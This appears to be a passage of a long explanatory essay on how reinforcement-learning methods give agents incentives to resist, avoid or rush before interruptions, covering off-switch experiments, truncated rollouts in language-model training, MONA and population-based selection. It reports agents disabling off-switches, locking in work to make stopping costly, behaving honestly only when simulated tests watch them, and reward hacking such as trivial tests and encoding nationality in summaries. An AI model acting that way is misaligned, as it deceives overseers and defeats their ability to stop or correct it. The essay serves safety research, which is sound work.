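Their model centers on the function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually happens when the agent has policy π and is in state s. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent a robot with a damaged motor, a manager who replaces "copy the next table" with "wait", or a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation before letting it act.

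Learning algorithms optimize several different objectives, which all lead to the same policy as long as the agent's chosen actions are carried out. Langlois and Everitt worked out which policy each objective leads to when the chosen actions are not carried out.

The most direct objective is the total reward the agent collects, including the effect of any overrides. Evolution strategies optimize this total by trying many slightly different policies and moving towards the ones that scored best, without estimating the value of any single step. Overrides lower some of the scores, so the search adapts to them.

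Q-learning aims at *Bellman optimality*, which requires its estimates to satisfy this equation for every state and action:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average of max Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for the action, and the average runs over the states s′ that might follow. The override function does not appear in the equation, so the solution cannot depend on it and is the best policy for the task without overrides.

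A third kind of algorithm estimates the value of its own current policy and then improves that policy. Where Q-learning uses the maximum value over next actions, this kind uses the value of a single next action, which is ambiguous when the agent is overridden. If the algorithm uses the action the agent intended, it is *virtual Sarsa*, called Safe Sarsa in the 2016 proofs, and it ends up at the same policy as Q-learning. If it uses the action that was executed, it is *empirical Sarsa*, and its estimates describe the interrupted behaviour. Empirical Sarsa may never converge, because in some tasks no policy satisfies its equations.

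An agent that takes overrides into account can avoid them in two ways. It can steer towards states where overrides are rarer, for example by disabling an off-switch or by leaving the company's website half-moved so that the manager hesitates to pause the agent. Or it can change its present action so that the overseer lets it through. Maximising total reward gives an agent a reason to do both. Empirical Sarsa gives it a reason to do only the first, because the algorithm counts overrides at later steps but treats the present action as if nobody could alter it. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa give it no reason to do either.

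### The off-switch, the whisky and the simulated test

Langlois and Everitt trained all four algorithms on a version of the off-switch board and on a smaller version of the whisky board, where a drink makes most of the agent's later moves random.

| Algorithm | Type | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | No | Yes |
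| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | On-policy | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa's result was the least steady. Late in training, some of its runs switched back and forth between the two routes, which the researchers attributed to a learning rate that never decreased.

No algorithm did well on both boards. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone because they ignore anything that changes their actions, and they drank the whisky for the same reason. These algorithms do not distinguish between a person's decision to stop the agent and damage that prevents it from carrying out its plan. A robot trained this way would accept being paused, but it would not try to protect its motors either.

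Engineers can avoid this by choosing how to record each kind of interference. If the program records the move the agent intended after drinking, Q-learning treats the random stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. The same program can record the off-switch as a change of action. This works only if the interference depends on what the agent chooses in its current state, not on its whole policy.

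In a third experiment, the supervisor did look at the whole policy. The agent chose between a simulated task and the real one, but got the other one 10% of the time. In either task it could do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. The simulated task gave a reward of 0 for honest work and 1 for the exploit, and the real task gave 2 for honest work and 3 for the exploit. Before the agent acted on the real task, the supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the agent exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real attempt, and the agent lost 3 points.

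In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit it and were caught. Empirical Sarsa retreated to the simulation and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy worked honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. This earned about 2.7 points on average, compared with about 1.8 for honest work. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest scores may be preferable, because their failures show the overseer that something is wrong with the reward.

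They also tried REINFORCE, an early *policy-gradient* method, meaning it raises the probability of actions followed by good results and lowers the probability of the others. The agent had three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1, and the override rule favoured whichever action the agent's own policy made least likely. REINFORCE split its choices between the first two actions and almost never chose the third, so the rule executed the third about 69% of the time. The agent averaged −0.54, while an evolution strategy reached 0.55 and choosing at random would have averaged 0. The researchers left the explanation to future work. The likely cause is that each time the rule forced the third action and it scored −1, REINFORCE lowered its own probability of choosing that action, which made the rule force it more often.

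### How a language model gets credit for an attempt

Engineers mostly train language-model agents with later policy-gradient methods. In PPO, a second model called the *critic* estimates the reward to expect, and training reinforces what did better than the estimate. GRPO has no critic. As Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, explain, it samples a group of attempts at the same task and scores each one against the others:

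advantage = (reward of this attempt − group average) / spread of the group's rewards

The spread is the standard deviation. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual setup for agents, in which the only reward comes when the interaction ends.

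The training program records the words the model wrote, even if the software around the model refused to carry them out. An override therefore reaches the model as a reply from the environment, like an error message. Each update then moves the model towards whatever raised total reward, including the effects of interruptions, as an evolution strategy would. This assumes that the overseer reacts to what the model writes rather than to its policy as a whole. According to Langlois and Everitt's analysis, such a model has an incentive to avoid overrides and to make its present action look acceptable.

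Training also contains many stops. In the training report *Maco-RL* (November 2026), each update uses 32 tasks with eight attempts each. Each attempt at a software task is limited to 150 steps, one hour, and either 96,000 or 128,000 tokens written by the model, depending on the stage. Once 80% of a group has finished, the system also ends any attempt that has been running for 40 minutes, so that a few slow attempts don't hold up the rest. A 45-minute attempt would therefore be cut off only if enough of the others finished quickly.

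If a stop lowered the reward of every attempt in a group by the same amount, subtracting the group average would cancel the reduction, and the agent would learn nothing from it. Limits on time and length don't cancel out, because they lower the reward of the slower attempts.

### Three ways to score an unfinished attempt

In the earlier example, an agent chose between a careful route (ten steps for a reward of 1) and a quick one (four steps for 0.8). Which route training favors depends heavily on how it treats rollouts that are cut off. The example assumed no discounting, as is common in language-model training, so only interruptions can make the quick route look better.

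| What happens to a cut-off attempt | 5% chance of a stop at each step | Every attempt stops after step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| It scores zero | Quick route, 0.652 to 0.599 | Quick route, 0.8 to 0 |
| Training discards it | Careful route, 1 to 0.8 | Neither, as no careful attempt remains |
| It earns an accurate estimate of its eventual reward | Careful route, 1 to 0.8 | Careful route, 1 to 0.8 |

Missing answers commonly receive a reward of zero when a program can check the model's answer. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) does this, and the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all cut off, because every reward is the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this happening in a beginner's exercise, where a limit of 256 tokens cut off every attempt and the reward stayed flat. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of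 about 3.

When a length limit cuts off only some answers, the model learns to write shorter ones. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens, which cut off about a tenth of the answers at first, and that share fell quickly during training. Some researchers want this effect. ThinkPrune, a method described in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), gives zero reward to any answer over a length limit and tightens the limit in rounds.

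The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest measurements, on models trained to solve mathematics problems. At the start of training, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off about 40% of the answers, which scored zero. The average reward is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do, so improving either one raises it. For the first 100 updates, nearly all of the gain came from finishing more often, while the accuracy of the finished answers dropped sharply. Harder problems that used to be cut off were now reaching an answer and entering the average, so the drop doesn't prove that the model's reasoning was becoming less careful.

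Later results from the same project suggest that the model lost little by being brief. Its average answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, yet in tests with a limit of 32,000 tokens it was about as accurate as the model it started from. But the reward for a mathematics problem depends on whether the final answer is right, which is nearly all that matters in that task, whereas a database agent's reward may miss errors that the agent left in its work by skipping tests.

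Whether zero is the wrong score for a cut-off attempt depends on what the limit is for. Gholipour and colleagues note that training on cut-off attempts can be exactly right if the task really ends at the limit, but is generally wrong if the goal is to learn the task without a limit. Pardo and colleagues drew the same distinction for time limits. Some systems end an attempt early because it looks likely to fail, and count it as a failure. Direct measurement showed that 2.7% of the attempts stopped by one such system, ESPO, would have succeeded.

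Leaving unfinished attempts out of training removes the reason to hurry, but it also removes the penalty for being cut off. Suppose a third route took 30 steps and gave a reward of 1.05. With a 5% chance of a stop at each step, the agent would finish it only about a fifth of the time, yet training would rank it above the other two. The Skywork researchers saw a similar effect when they discarded unfinished attempts. The finished answers became more accurate, but the share of answers cut off rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. They called this a form of reward hacking.

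Discarding can also hide the faults of a quick route, as it hid the jams of the fast copying tool in the earlier example.

The Skywork team also tried a halfway version, which keeps the zeros in the group average but does not train on the text of the cut-off attempts. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents that search for information, does much the same with attempts that exceed its token or turn limits. This method still favors quick attempts. Take a group of four careful and four quick attempts, all stopped after step 6, and count the careful ones as zero. The average is 0.4 and the spread is 0.4, so each quick attempt has an advantage of +1. Training does not push the careful attempts down directly, but it still pushes the quick ones up, which makes the careful route less likely.

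*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, applies partial-episode bootstrapping to text. It cuts every answer after 8,000 tokens, updates the model and lets the unfinished answers continue in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens. For an unfinished answer, the critic estimates the rest of the score. The method assumes that writing one more token would hardly change the expected reward, so it treats the value just after the cut as equal to the value just before it. The trained model solved 62% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, about the same as a model trained with ordinary PPO, and its training took 60% less time.

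The estimates are least reliable near the cut. *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) discards the steps closest to it, and the ByteDance method can leave out the latest tokens. The critic learns only from finished answers and their actual rewards, so errors in one estimate don't carry into the next. But an answer that reaches 24,000 tokens without a solution still earns nothing, and the critic learns that too. The model therefore still has a reason to hurry because of the 24,000-token limit, but not because of the 8,000-token cut.

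In the route example, the estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. With a 5% chance of a stop at each step, and quick attempts credited correctly, the careful route still scores higher as long as its unfinished attempts receive more than about 0.5 on average. Overestimates are more worrying, because they act like compensatory rewards that are too large. A critic that reads the transcript could also teach the model to describe its progress in flattering terms.

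All of these methods are on-policy or close to it. A team using GRPO could remove the agent's reason to hurry by changing how it scores cut-off attempts. An off-policy method could still leave that reason in place if the team scored those attempts as zero.

Another option is to make the model answer when its budget runs out. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTurn*, train agents that examine images by zooming in on parts of them over several turns. They describe two earlier agents: DeepEyes, whose training counts attempts that run out of turns as wrong, and Mini-o3, whose training ignores them. Mini-o3 scored 48.0% on the hardest set of one benchmark with 32 turns but only 26.5% with four, because it kept asking to zoom in until it was cut off without answering. AdaTurn tells the agent its budget at the start and varies the budget during training. If the agent asks for another look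 on its last turn, the system undoes the request, tells the agent that its budget is used up and scores the answer it then gives. This agent scored 39.0% with four turns and 48.1% with 32, so it learned to work within a short budget without becoming hasty with a long one.

### Pauses that leave no trace in training

Large training runs also interrupt models for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. In the computing cluster behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), more urgent work can displace any running job at any time. *DeepSeek-V4* points out that restarting the interrupted answers from the beginning is mathematically incorrect, because short answers are more likely to survive. In the route example, if the model chooses the two routes equally often and each step carries a 5% chance of a restart with a fresh choice, about 58% of the finished attempts will be quick ones. The training data then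 favours quick attempts even though every reward is accurate and no interrupted attempt is scored as zero.

DeepSeek's system instead saves every token as the model writes it, along with the model's working memory of the text so far, and continues from the same place after an interruption. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) extends this to planned pauses for switching to an updated version of the model, and aims for interrupted attempts to "resume as if never stopped". The model then loses no reward or steps to a pause, so training gives it no reason to rush or lock in work before one.

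The same method could cover a manager's pause if the training system resumes the job and scores it at the end. But the agent would learn nothing about handovers, because the pause doesn't change the text the model reads.

### What off-policy training means for language models

Language-model training has become partly off-policy, but the reason is speed. Producing attempts takes up much of the time in a training run, so many systems keep producing them while the model is being updated, and the model has changed by the time an attempt is used. Gholipour and colleagues describe how engineers correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the older version that wrote it. A token with a probability of 0.2 under the older version and 0.3 under the current one counts one and a half times. Other systems store old attempts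 and reuse them with similar corrections.

This is off-policy learning by the usual definition, but it still learns the value of the current model's own behaviour in an environment that cuts attempts off. A careful attempt stopped after step 6 scores zero, and multiplying that score by any weight still gives zero.

The method Armstrong studied, which gives more weight to attempts that interruptions made rare, would help. With a 5% chance of a stop at each step, the careful route finishes 59.9% of the time, so counting each finished attempt 1/0.599, or about 1.67, times brings its average back to 1. The method works only if engineers know how likely each stop was. It cannot correct for a limit that always falls after step 6, because the careful route then has no finished attempts to count.

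Q-learning and its relatives change the objective, and the 2016 result depends on that change. They remain unusual for language models. The September 2025 survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* says that such value-based methods are not primary components of the standard training frameworks. One obstacle is that a language model starts with sensible probabilities for every next word, but Q-learning needs a table or network of values, and training from random values would be hopeless. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) avoids this by calculating the initial values from the model's probabilities and a separate estimate of how well the text is going.

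*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trains a critic that predicts, in words, how the rest of an attempt will go. The critic learns by making each prediction agree with the one a step later, so it needs no complete attempts from the current model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares Q-learning with policy gradients on finding paths through a network. It studies Q-learning both with a reward for the whole path and with rewards for individual steps.

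None of these works trained its models with interruptions, and there seems to be no published test of whether a language model trained by Q-learning would ignore them. The nearest experiment, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used GRPO. Çağatan and Zhao trained small models on an island board, where walking into the water ends the attempt and every step loses a point. The models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They seem to have mistaken it for the goal, and training encouraged the mistake because drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering. A variant of GRPO that assigned credit step by step made no difference. These models sought an early end because it stopped their losses, whereas an agent that rushes does so because an early end would deprive it of a reward.

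Q-learning's guarantee may not carry over to a language model. The proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly, but a model that writes code will never see most possible situations even once. The training program would also have to treat a whole command as one action and record the manager's pause as "wait", not as the command the model wrote or as the end of the attempt.

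If off-policy learning did remove the incentive, it would bring the whisky problem with it. Suppose the software around a coding agent blocks dangerous deletions of database tables by quietly replacing them with a command that does nothing. A Q-learning agent would learn to value the deletion as if it went through, and might keep proposing it for as long as the block lasted. An engineer reading the logs would see the problem, as the overseer did in the simulated test. But if somebody removed the block, the agent's next deletion command would destroy the tables.

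### Training a drone to expect overrides

In the drone study from October 2026, Conrad and colleagues told the agent about interruptions instead of hiding them. At each step, the drone received the turn it last proposed and a signal for whether a supervisor had replaced that turn. They trained three designs, which differ in how they combine this information with the drone's memory of its surroundings, and compared them with a standard agent.

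All the agents learned with PPO over five million steps. The share of flights containing an override rose from zero to half over the first two million. Each override began at a random moment and lasted 5 to 20 steps, during which one of four simulated supervisors controlled the drone. One supervisor steered away from the destination and towards other aircraft. A fifth, which held the drone's course as might happen if the radio link were lost, appeared only in testing.

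After an override, the standard agent collided in 15% of the flights where an uninterrupted copy did not, compared with 4% to 6% for the three new designs. The new designs also performed as well as the standard agent when nobody interrupted them. The standard agent had trained on the same overrides, so experience of being interrupted was not enough. The new designs did better because they knew which movements had been their own. Clearing the drone's memory when it regained control made performance worse, because this also erased useful information about nearby aircraft.

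One long override did more harm than several short ones. Four overrides of 5 steps each caused about 30% of otherwise successful flights to fail, while a single 20-step override caused 48% to fail. In tests of 40 flights per design with a human operator taking over, the standard agent failed about 65% of the time and the new designs 21% to 25%. The evidence comes from a two-dimensional simulation with one human operator.

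The study measured what the drone did after an override, which the drone could not foresee, but the training method would not make an agent ignore overrides that it could foresee. The method excludes overridden steps when it trains the drone's choices, but only after calculating credit for every step, and each step's credit includes what happened over roughly the next 17 steps. The turns the drone made just before a takeover therefore receive part of the credit or blame for the supervisor's flying. This could teach the drone little about avoiding overrides in these simulations, because the overrides began at random whatever the drone did. If a coding agent were trained by the same rule and paused at five o'clock every day, its choices at 4:55 would receive credit for the state in which the pause left its work.

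## Would myopic training remove the incentive?

The coding agent has a reason to prepare for the five o'clock pause only if training gives its actions at 4:40 credit for what happens later. *Myopic training* removes that credit by rewarding each action only for its immediate result or for somebody's immediate approval. In an algorithm with a discount factor γ, training is fully myopic when γ is 0 and partly myopic when γ is low.

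Engineers usually train language-model agents non-myopically. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the typical setup as a single reward at the end with no discounting. Under this setup, the first command gets as much credit as the last.

### Paying now to stay running

In the earlier lock-in example, an agent gave up 0.1 of its reward to make stopping it more costly, which raised its chance of finishing from 20% to 70%. Suppose it gives up the 0.1 now but gets its reward of 1 for finishing ten steps later. Locking in then changes its expected return by

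γ¹⁰ × (0.7 − 0.2) − 0.1

The agent gains from locking in only if γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.2, which means γ must be above about 0.85. With γ = 0.99, it gains 0.35. With γ = 0.8, it would lose about 0.05, so it leaves the operator free to stop it.

The threshold depends on how much the agent gives up and how soon the reward comes:

| Reward given up now | Lock-in pays, 10 steps ahead, if γ is above | Lock-in pays, 2 steps ahead, if γ is above |
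|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Myopia therefore works well against lock-in that the agent prepares long in advance by giving up a lot of reward, and poorly against lock-in just before a stop that requires giving up little. The last row matters for the database job, because the agent may have to leave the website half-moved at some point anyway, and it might lose no reward by doing so at 4:58.

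The same reasoning applies to resisting a stop. Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that earns a fixed reward at every step and can permanently remove the risk of shutdown by taking over from its operators. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to take over. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance, it would give up as much as 3.74 steps' worth. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% chance, it would not take over even if the only penalty were losing the ordinary reward for the step the takeover uses.

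If resisting doesn't use up a step, myopia gives much less protection. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right or shut itself down. For most ways of assigning rewards to these places, shutting down is the least likely of the three to be the best choice at any discount rate. Staying on doesn't require the agent to give up reward now for reward later, so a short horizon doesn't discourage it.

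### Haste without a deadline

A low discount factor works like a high hazard rate, so it can make an agent hurry even when nobody stops it. In the example of the careful and quick routes, the agent takes the quick route when γ¹⁰ < 0.8γ⁴, which means γ is below about 0.963.

An agent with γ = 0.9 skips its tests whether or not the manager plans a pause. Comparing afternoons with and without a planned pause would correctly show that the pause does not make it rush, but the company would still have an agent that never runs its tests.

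Engineers can't easily choose a discount factor that prevents both lock-in and rushing. To stop the agent from giving up 0.1 for lock-in, they have to set γ below 0.85, but the agent already takes the quick route at values well above that. If lock-in required giving up 0.4, a γ of 0.97 would prevent it and keep the agent on the careful route. However, a 0.7% chance of a stop at each step would then be enough to push the agent onto the quick route, compared with 3.7% for an agent that does not discount.

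*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports a simulation in which an agent could take a small reward of 4 at every step or wait for larger ones, with no interruptions. With a discount factor γ of 0.4 or below, the agent always took the small reward and collected 792 in total. With γ at 0.6 or above, it waited and collected 33,000.

Shortening the training examples, rather than the reward horizon, can also make an agent finish too soon. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studies agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Agents trained on short examples gave up too early, while those trained on very long ones kept working unnecessarily. Short examples tend to leave out the later stages of a job, including checking the work, which the database agent also skips when it hurries.

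With γ at exactly 0, the agent has no reason to start either route, because neither gives any reward on its first step. A fully myopic agent needs some signal at each step about whether it is on the right track.

### Approval in place of later reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose getting that signal from an overseer. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Training scores each action as

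immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer, a person or another model, must judge the action without observing its consequences. The training program then splits each attempt into single steps and trains on each one separately, so reward from a later step never counts toward an earlier one.

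In principle, this solves both of the problems above. If the overseer thinks that the first careful step leads to a result worth 1 and the first quick step to a result worth 0.8, the agent takes the careful step even though it gives no weight to the future. It also gains nothing at 4:40 from still being at work at 5:10. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence its present situation and the scores for that action, but not later states or rewards.

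MONA is designed to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes early steps that let it collect a high reward later in a way its designers would not want. The MONA paper describes experiments in three environments, with agents trained using ordinary reinforcement learning and using MONA.

In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. After about 500 updates, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on tests that neither model had seen.

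In the second experiment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The best possible average score without using nationality was 0.4. With ordinary training, the model beat this by describing the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality. With MONA, it scored roughly 0.4, because training gave the summary no credit for the decision that followed.

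The third environment, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to an expected interruption. An agent on a 4×4 board earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. The agent can first block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for two points. It thus uses a few moves early to avoid being cut off later. This is resistance rather than rushing, and the attempt ends because the agent has finished its task, not because somebody decided to stop it.

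*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that DeepMind released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started some agents from a policy that always blocked the camera, and these agents stopped blocking it after training with MONA.

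These results relied on a very good approval signal, which DeepMind's researchers calculated from a policy that already did the task perfectly and pushed only one box. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, and with a long enough horizon it blocked the camera again.

MONA can also make agents less capable. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA agents will earn less reward than ordinarily trained ones "almost by definition", and can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see the point of it. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct.

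Heath replaced the perfect approval with something closer to what a company could build. Two simple models learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and the difference between their predictions became the approval. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and longer training might make it competent or bring the cheating back. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs.

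### An overseer who knows about the pause

MONA moves the judgement about the future from the agent to the overseer, so the overseer's judgement can reintroduce the pressure to hurry. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces the best policy for the original task when approval is ideal, meaning an exact estimate of what the best policy would earn from that point on. They present this as a favourable result about performance, but if the original task includes stops that end the reward, the best policy is to hurry.

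If an overseer knows that the agent has a 5% chance of being stopped at each step, and accurately estimates what it will finish, she gives the first careful step an approval of 0.599 and the first quick step 0.652. The agent therefore takes the quick step, even though it doesn't itself care about the future. An overseer who estimates the chance that the job gets done would also approve of leaving the website half-moved, because that makes finishing more likely.

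To avoid this, the overseer has to judge each step either as if nobody will stop the agent or by how useful it is to whoever resumes the work. The second standard gives the agent a reason to prepare for an interruption, which Q-learning doesn't do because it ignores interruptions. For example, the overseer can approve of a note for the morning shift, even though the note is useful only after the pause.

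How the overseer arrives at the approval matters a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues rank several methods by safety. In one of the safer methods, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next. A riskier method is to consult a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. Prices in a market on whether the migration will finish today would reflect the five o'clock pause, so approval based on them would again reward hurrying. The riskiest method is to run the attempt to the end and calculate the approval from the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

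They tested a method between these extremes on the loan task. A non-learning copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent started conveying nationality through its tone again. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be to score each step by letting a copy work until five o'clock and counting the finished tables. This would not reward haste directly, but steps that led to more finished tables by five would get more approval.

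MONA also doesn't prevent bad behaviour that fits within a single step. The agent still has an incentive to make its present action look good to the overseer. If one step covers a whole migration script, the agent can skip the tests in it, and deleting the old tables takes only one command. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. For the database job, the overseer would also need to see a deletion before it takes effect.

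### Selection can favour agents that plan ahead

All of this assumes that myopic training produces myopic behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that it may not, using a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Like lock-in, cooperating gives up a little now for more later. It loses the agent 0.5 in the present round and gains it 1 in the next. Always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5, so an agent that cares about later rounds should cooperate, while an agent with γ = 0 should defect every time.

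Agents trained with γ = 0 and a simple policy-gradient method defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many agents learn side by side and a program regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each agent's own learning was still fully myopic, but the program copied agents that happened to cooperate because they scored higher when it compared them.

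Companies also compare versions of a model and keep the better ones. Suppose a company trains many versions of the coding agent myopically and gives each a test job that an operator may stop. One version in ten happens to leave the website half-moved, which raises its chance of finishing from 20% to 70%. If the company keeps and copies only the versions that finish, the share that leave the website half-moved rises to 28% after one round, 58% after two and 83% after three, even though no version learned to value later reward.

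Even without this kind of selection, an agent trained by Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, although in any given round it gave a lower reward.

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent gets the benefit of its sacrifice. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, though cooperation remained as high as 20% in some small populations. The method did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommendation system.

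### Language models that already look ahead

A language model starts any myopic training with habits from its earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained to predict one word at a time still write coherent paragraphs. For the same reason, they say, MONA removes the reward for long-term scheming but does not guarantee that a model won't scheme.

Several studies have measured how language models weigh the present against the future. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that reasoning models chose later rewards when instructed to think about the future, and favoured the future when deciding for themselves as AI systems. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers could strengthen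 or reverse to make its answers more long-term or more short-term. The long-term shifts were cleaner, which suggests the model may have slightly favoured the long term to begin with. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports similar control over choices about money, and warns that a model might plan over a different horizon from the one its answers suggest.

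None of these studies compared models trained with short and long horizons, so they leave open whether myopic training would change such preferences. They do show that a model's choices can favour the future, which is a reason not to infer its horizon from the length of its training attempts.

*Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that training on an attempt, whether it lasts five minutes or a year, does not directly reward goals that reach beyond the attempt, and punishes them whenever they lead a model to give up reward within it. It still considers such goals somewhat more likely after long attempts, partly because the model has had more practice reasoning about distant consequences. But a model that already had a long-term goal might earn high approval at every step because it expected this to help the goal later, and training would then not penalize the goal.

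A model also has to work out where an attempt ends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses how long a reward-seeking model would think its current attempt lasts once a company is using it. If the coding agent treated its whole working day as one attempt, it could have a reason, absent in its short training runs, to avoid the five o'clock pause.

Redwood Research also suggests that MONA might produce a model that cares only about the score for its current action. Such a model might be less dangerous, since taking control of the world in a single action would be nearly impossible. To get the best performance from it, the company could then set the approval close to zero, so that every action is scored by the final result. This would undo the protection against lock-in, because the model would again lose reward whenever a pause stopped it from finishing, and it could lock in its work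 with a single action, such as pointing the website at a half-filled database.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test of how myopically trained agents behave when they expect to be interrupted. Langlois and Everitt used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 on the off-switch board, as Leike and colleagues had. The board's rewards imply, however, that a more myopic agent, with γ below about 0.84, would get a higher return by walking straight to the goal and risking a halt than by detouring to the button, so a good learner should leave the button alone. A small experiment could check this.

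The board on which Turner and colleagues announced a shutdown would be a harder test of myopic training. They varied the discount factor only for agents that were also penalised for changing what they could achieve. An ordinary agent there can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, and doing so carries no penalty, so any discount factor above zero favours disabling it.

Both boards test resistance. To test rushing, researchers could train three groups of agents, one with ordinary reinforcement learning, one with a low discount factor and one with MONA, and compare each group's work with and without an announced stop. The agents with a low discount factor should do equally poor work either way. The MONA agents would need two kinds of overseer, one who knew about the stop and one who did not, because how much they rushed would depend on the overseer's expectations as well as their own.

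## What should an agent do when a stop is announced in advance?

Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that both accepts a scheduled interruption and prepares for it, and they suspected that this might need a different solution from theirs. Their theorems describe agents that act as if nobody will interrupt them again, and such agents have no reason to prepare.

### A stop that left a train unsafe

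An agent that accepts a stop can still cause harm if its work is in a dangerous state when the stop comes. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt risky machines, recounts the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. An engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town for the night. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people. The rules that followed dealt with how to secure a stopped train.

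Stopping a chemical plant too abruptly can cause an accident, because cutting the power at the wrong moment in a reaction can release hot material held under pressure. Engineers therefore design a shutdown sequence in advance, and trained operators or automatic systems follow it until the plant reaches a defined safe state. Perez compares this with stopping an AI agent, which may leave behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent.

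The coding agent's plan includes deleting the old tables a week after the switch. If the agent has already scheduled the deletion on the company's server, pausing the agent won't cancel it. If the manager abandons the migration on Thursday, the server will still delete the tables the following week, and the company will lose the only complete copy of its records.

### Does the step make stopping cheaper?

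An agent that expects a stop might hand over its work or lock it in, and both can involve a burst of activity just before the stop. One way to tell them apart is to count a step as handover if it lowers what the operator loses by stopping the agent, and as lock-in if it raises that loss, whatever the agent's motive.

| What the agent does before five | Effect on the manager's loss if she stops it at five |
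|---|---|
| Saves its state and writes a note on how to resume | Lower: the morning shift can continue within minutes |
| Starts no new table after 4:50 | Lower: nobody has to work out which records are missing from a half-copied table |
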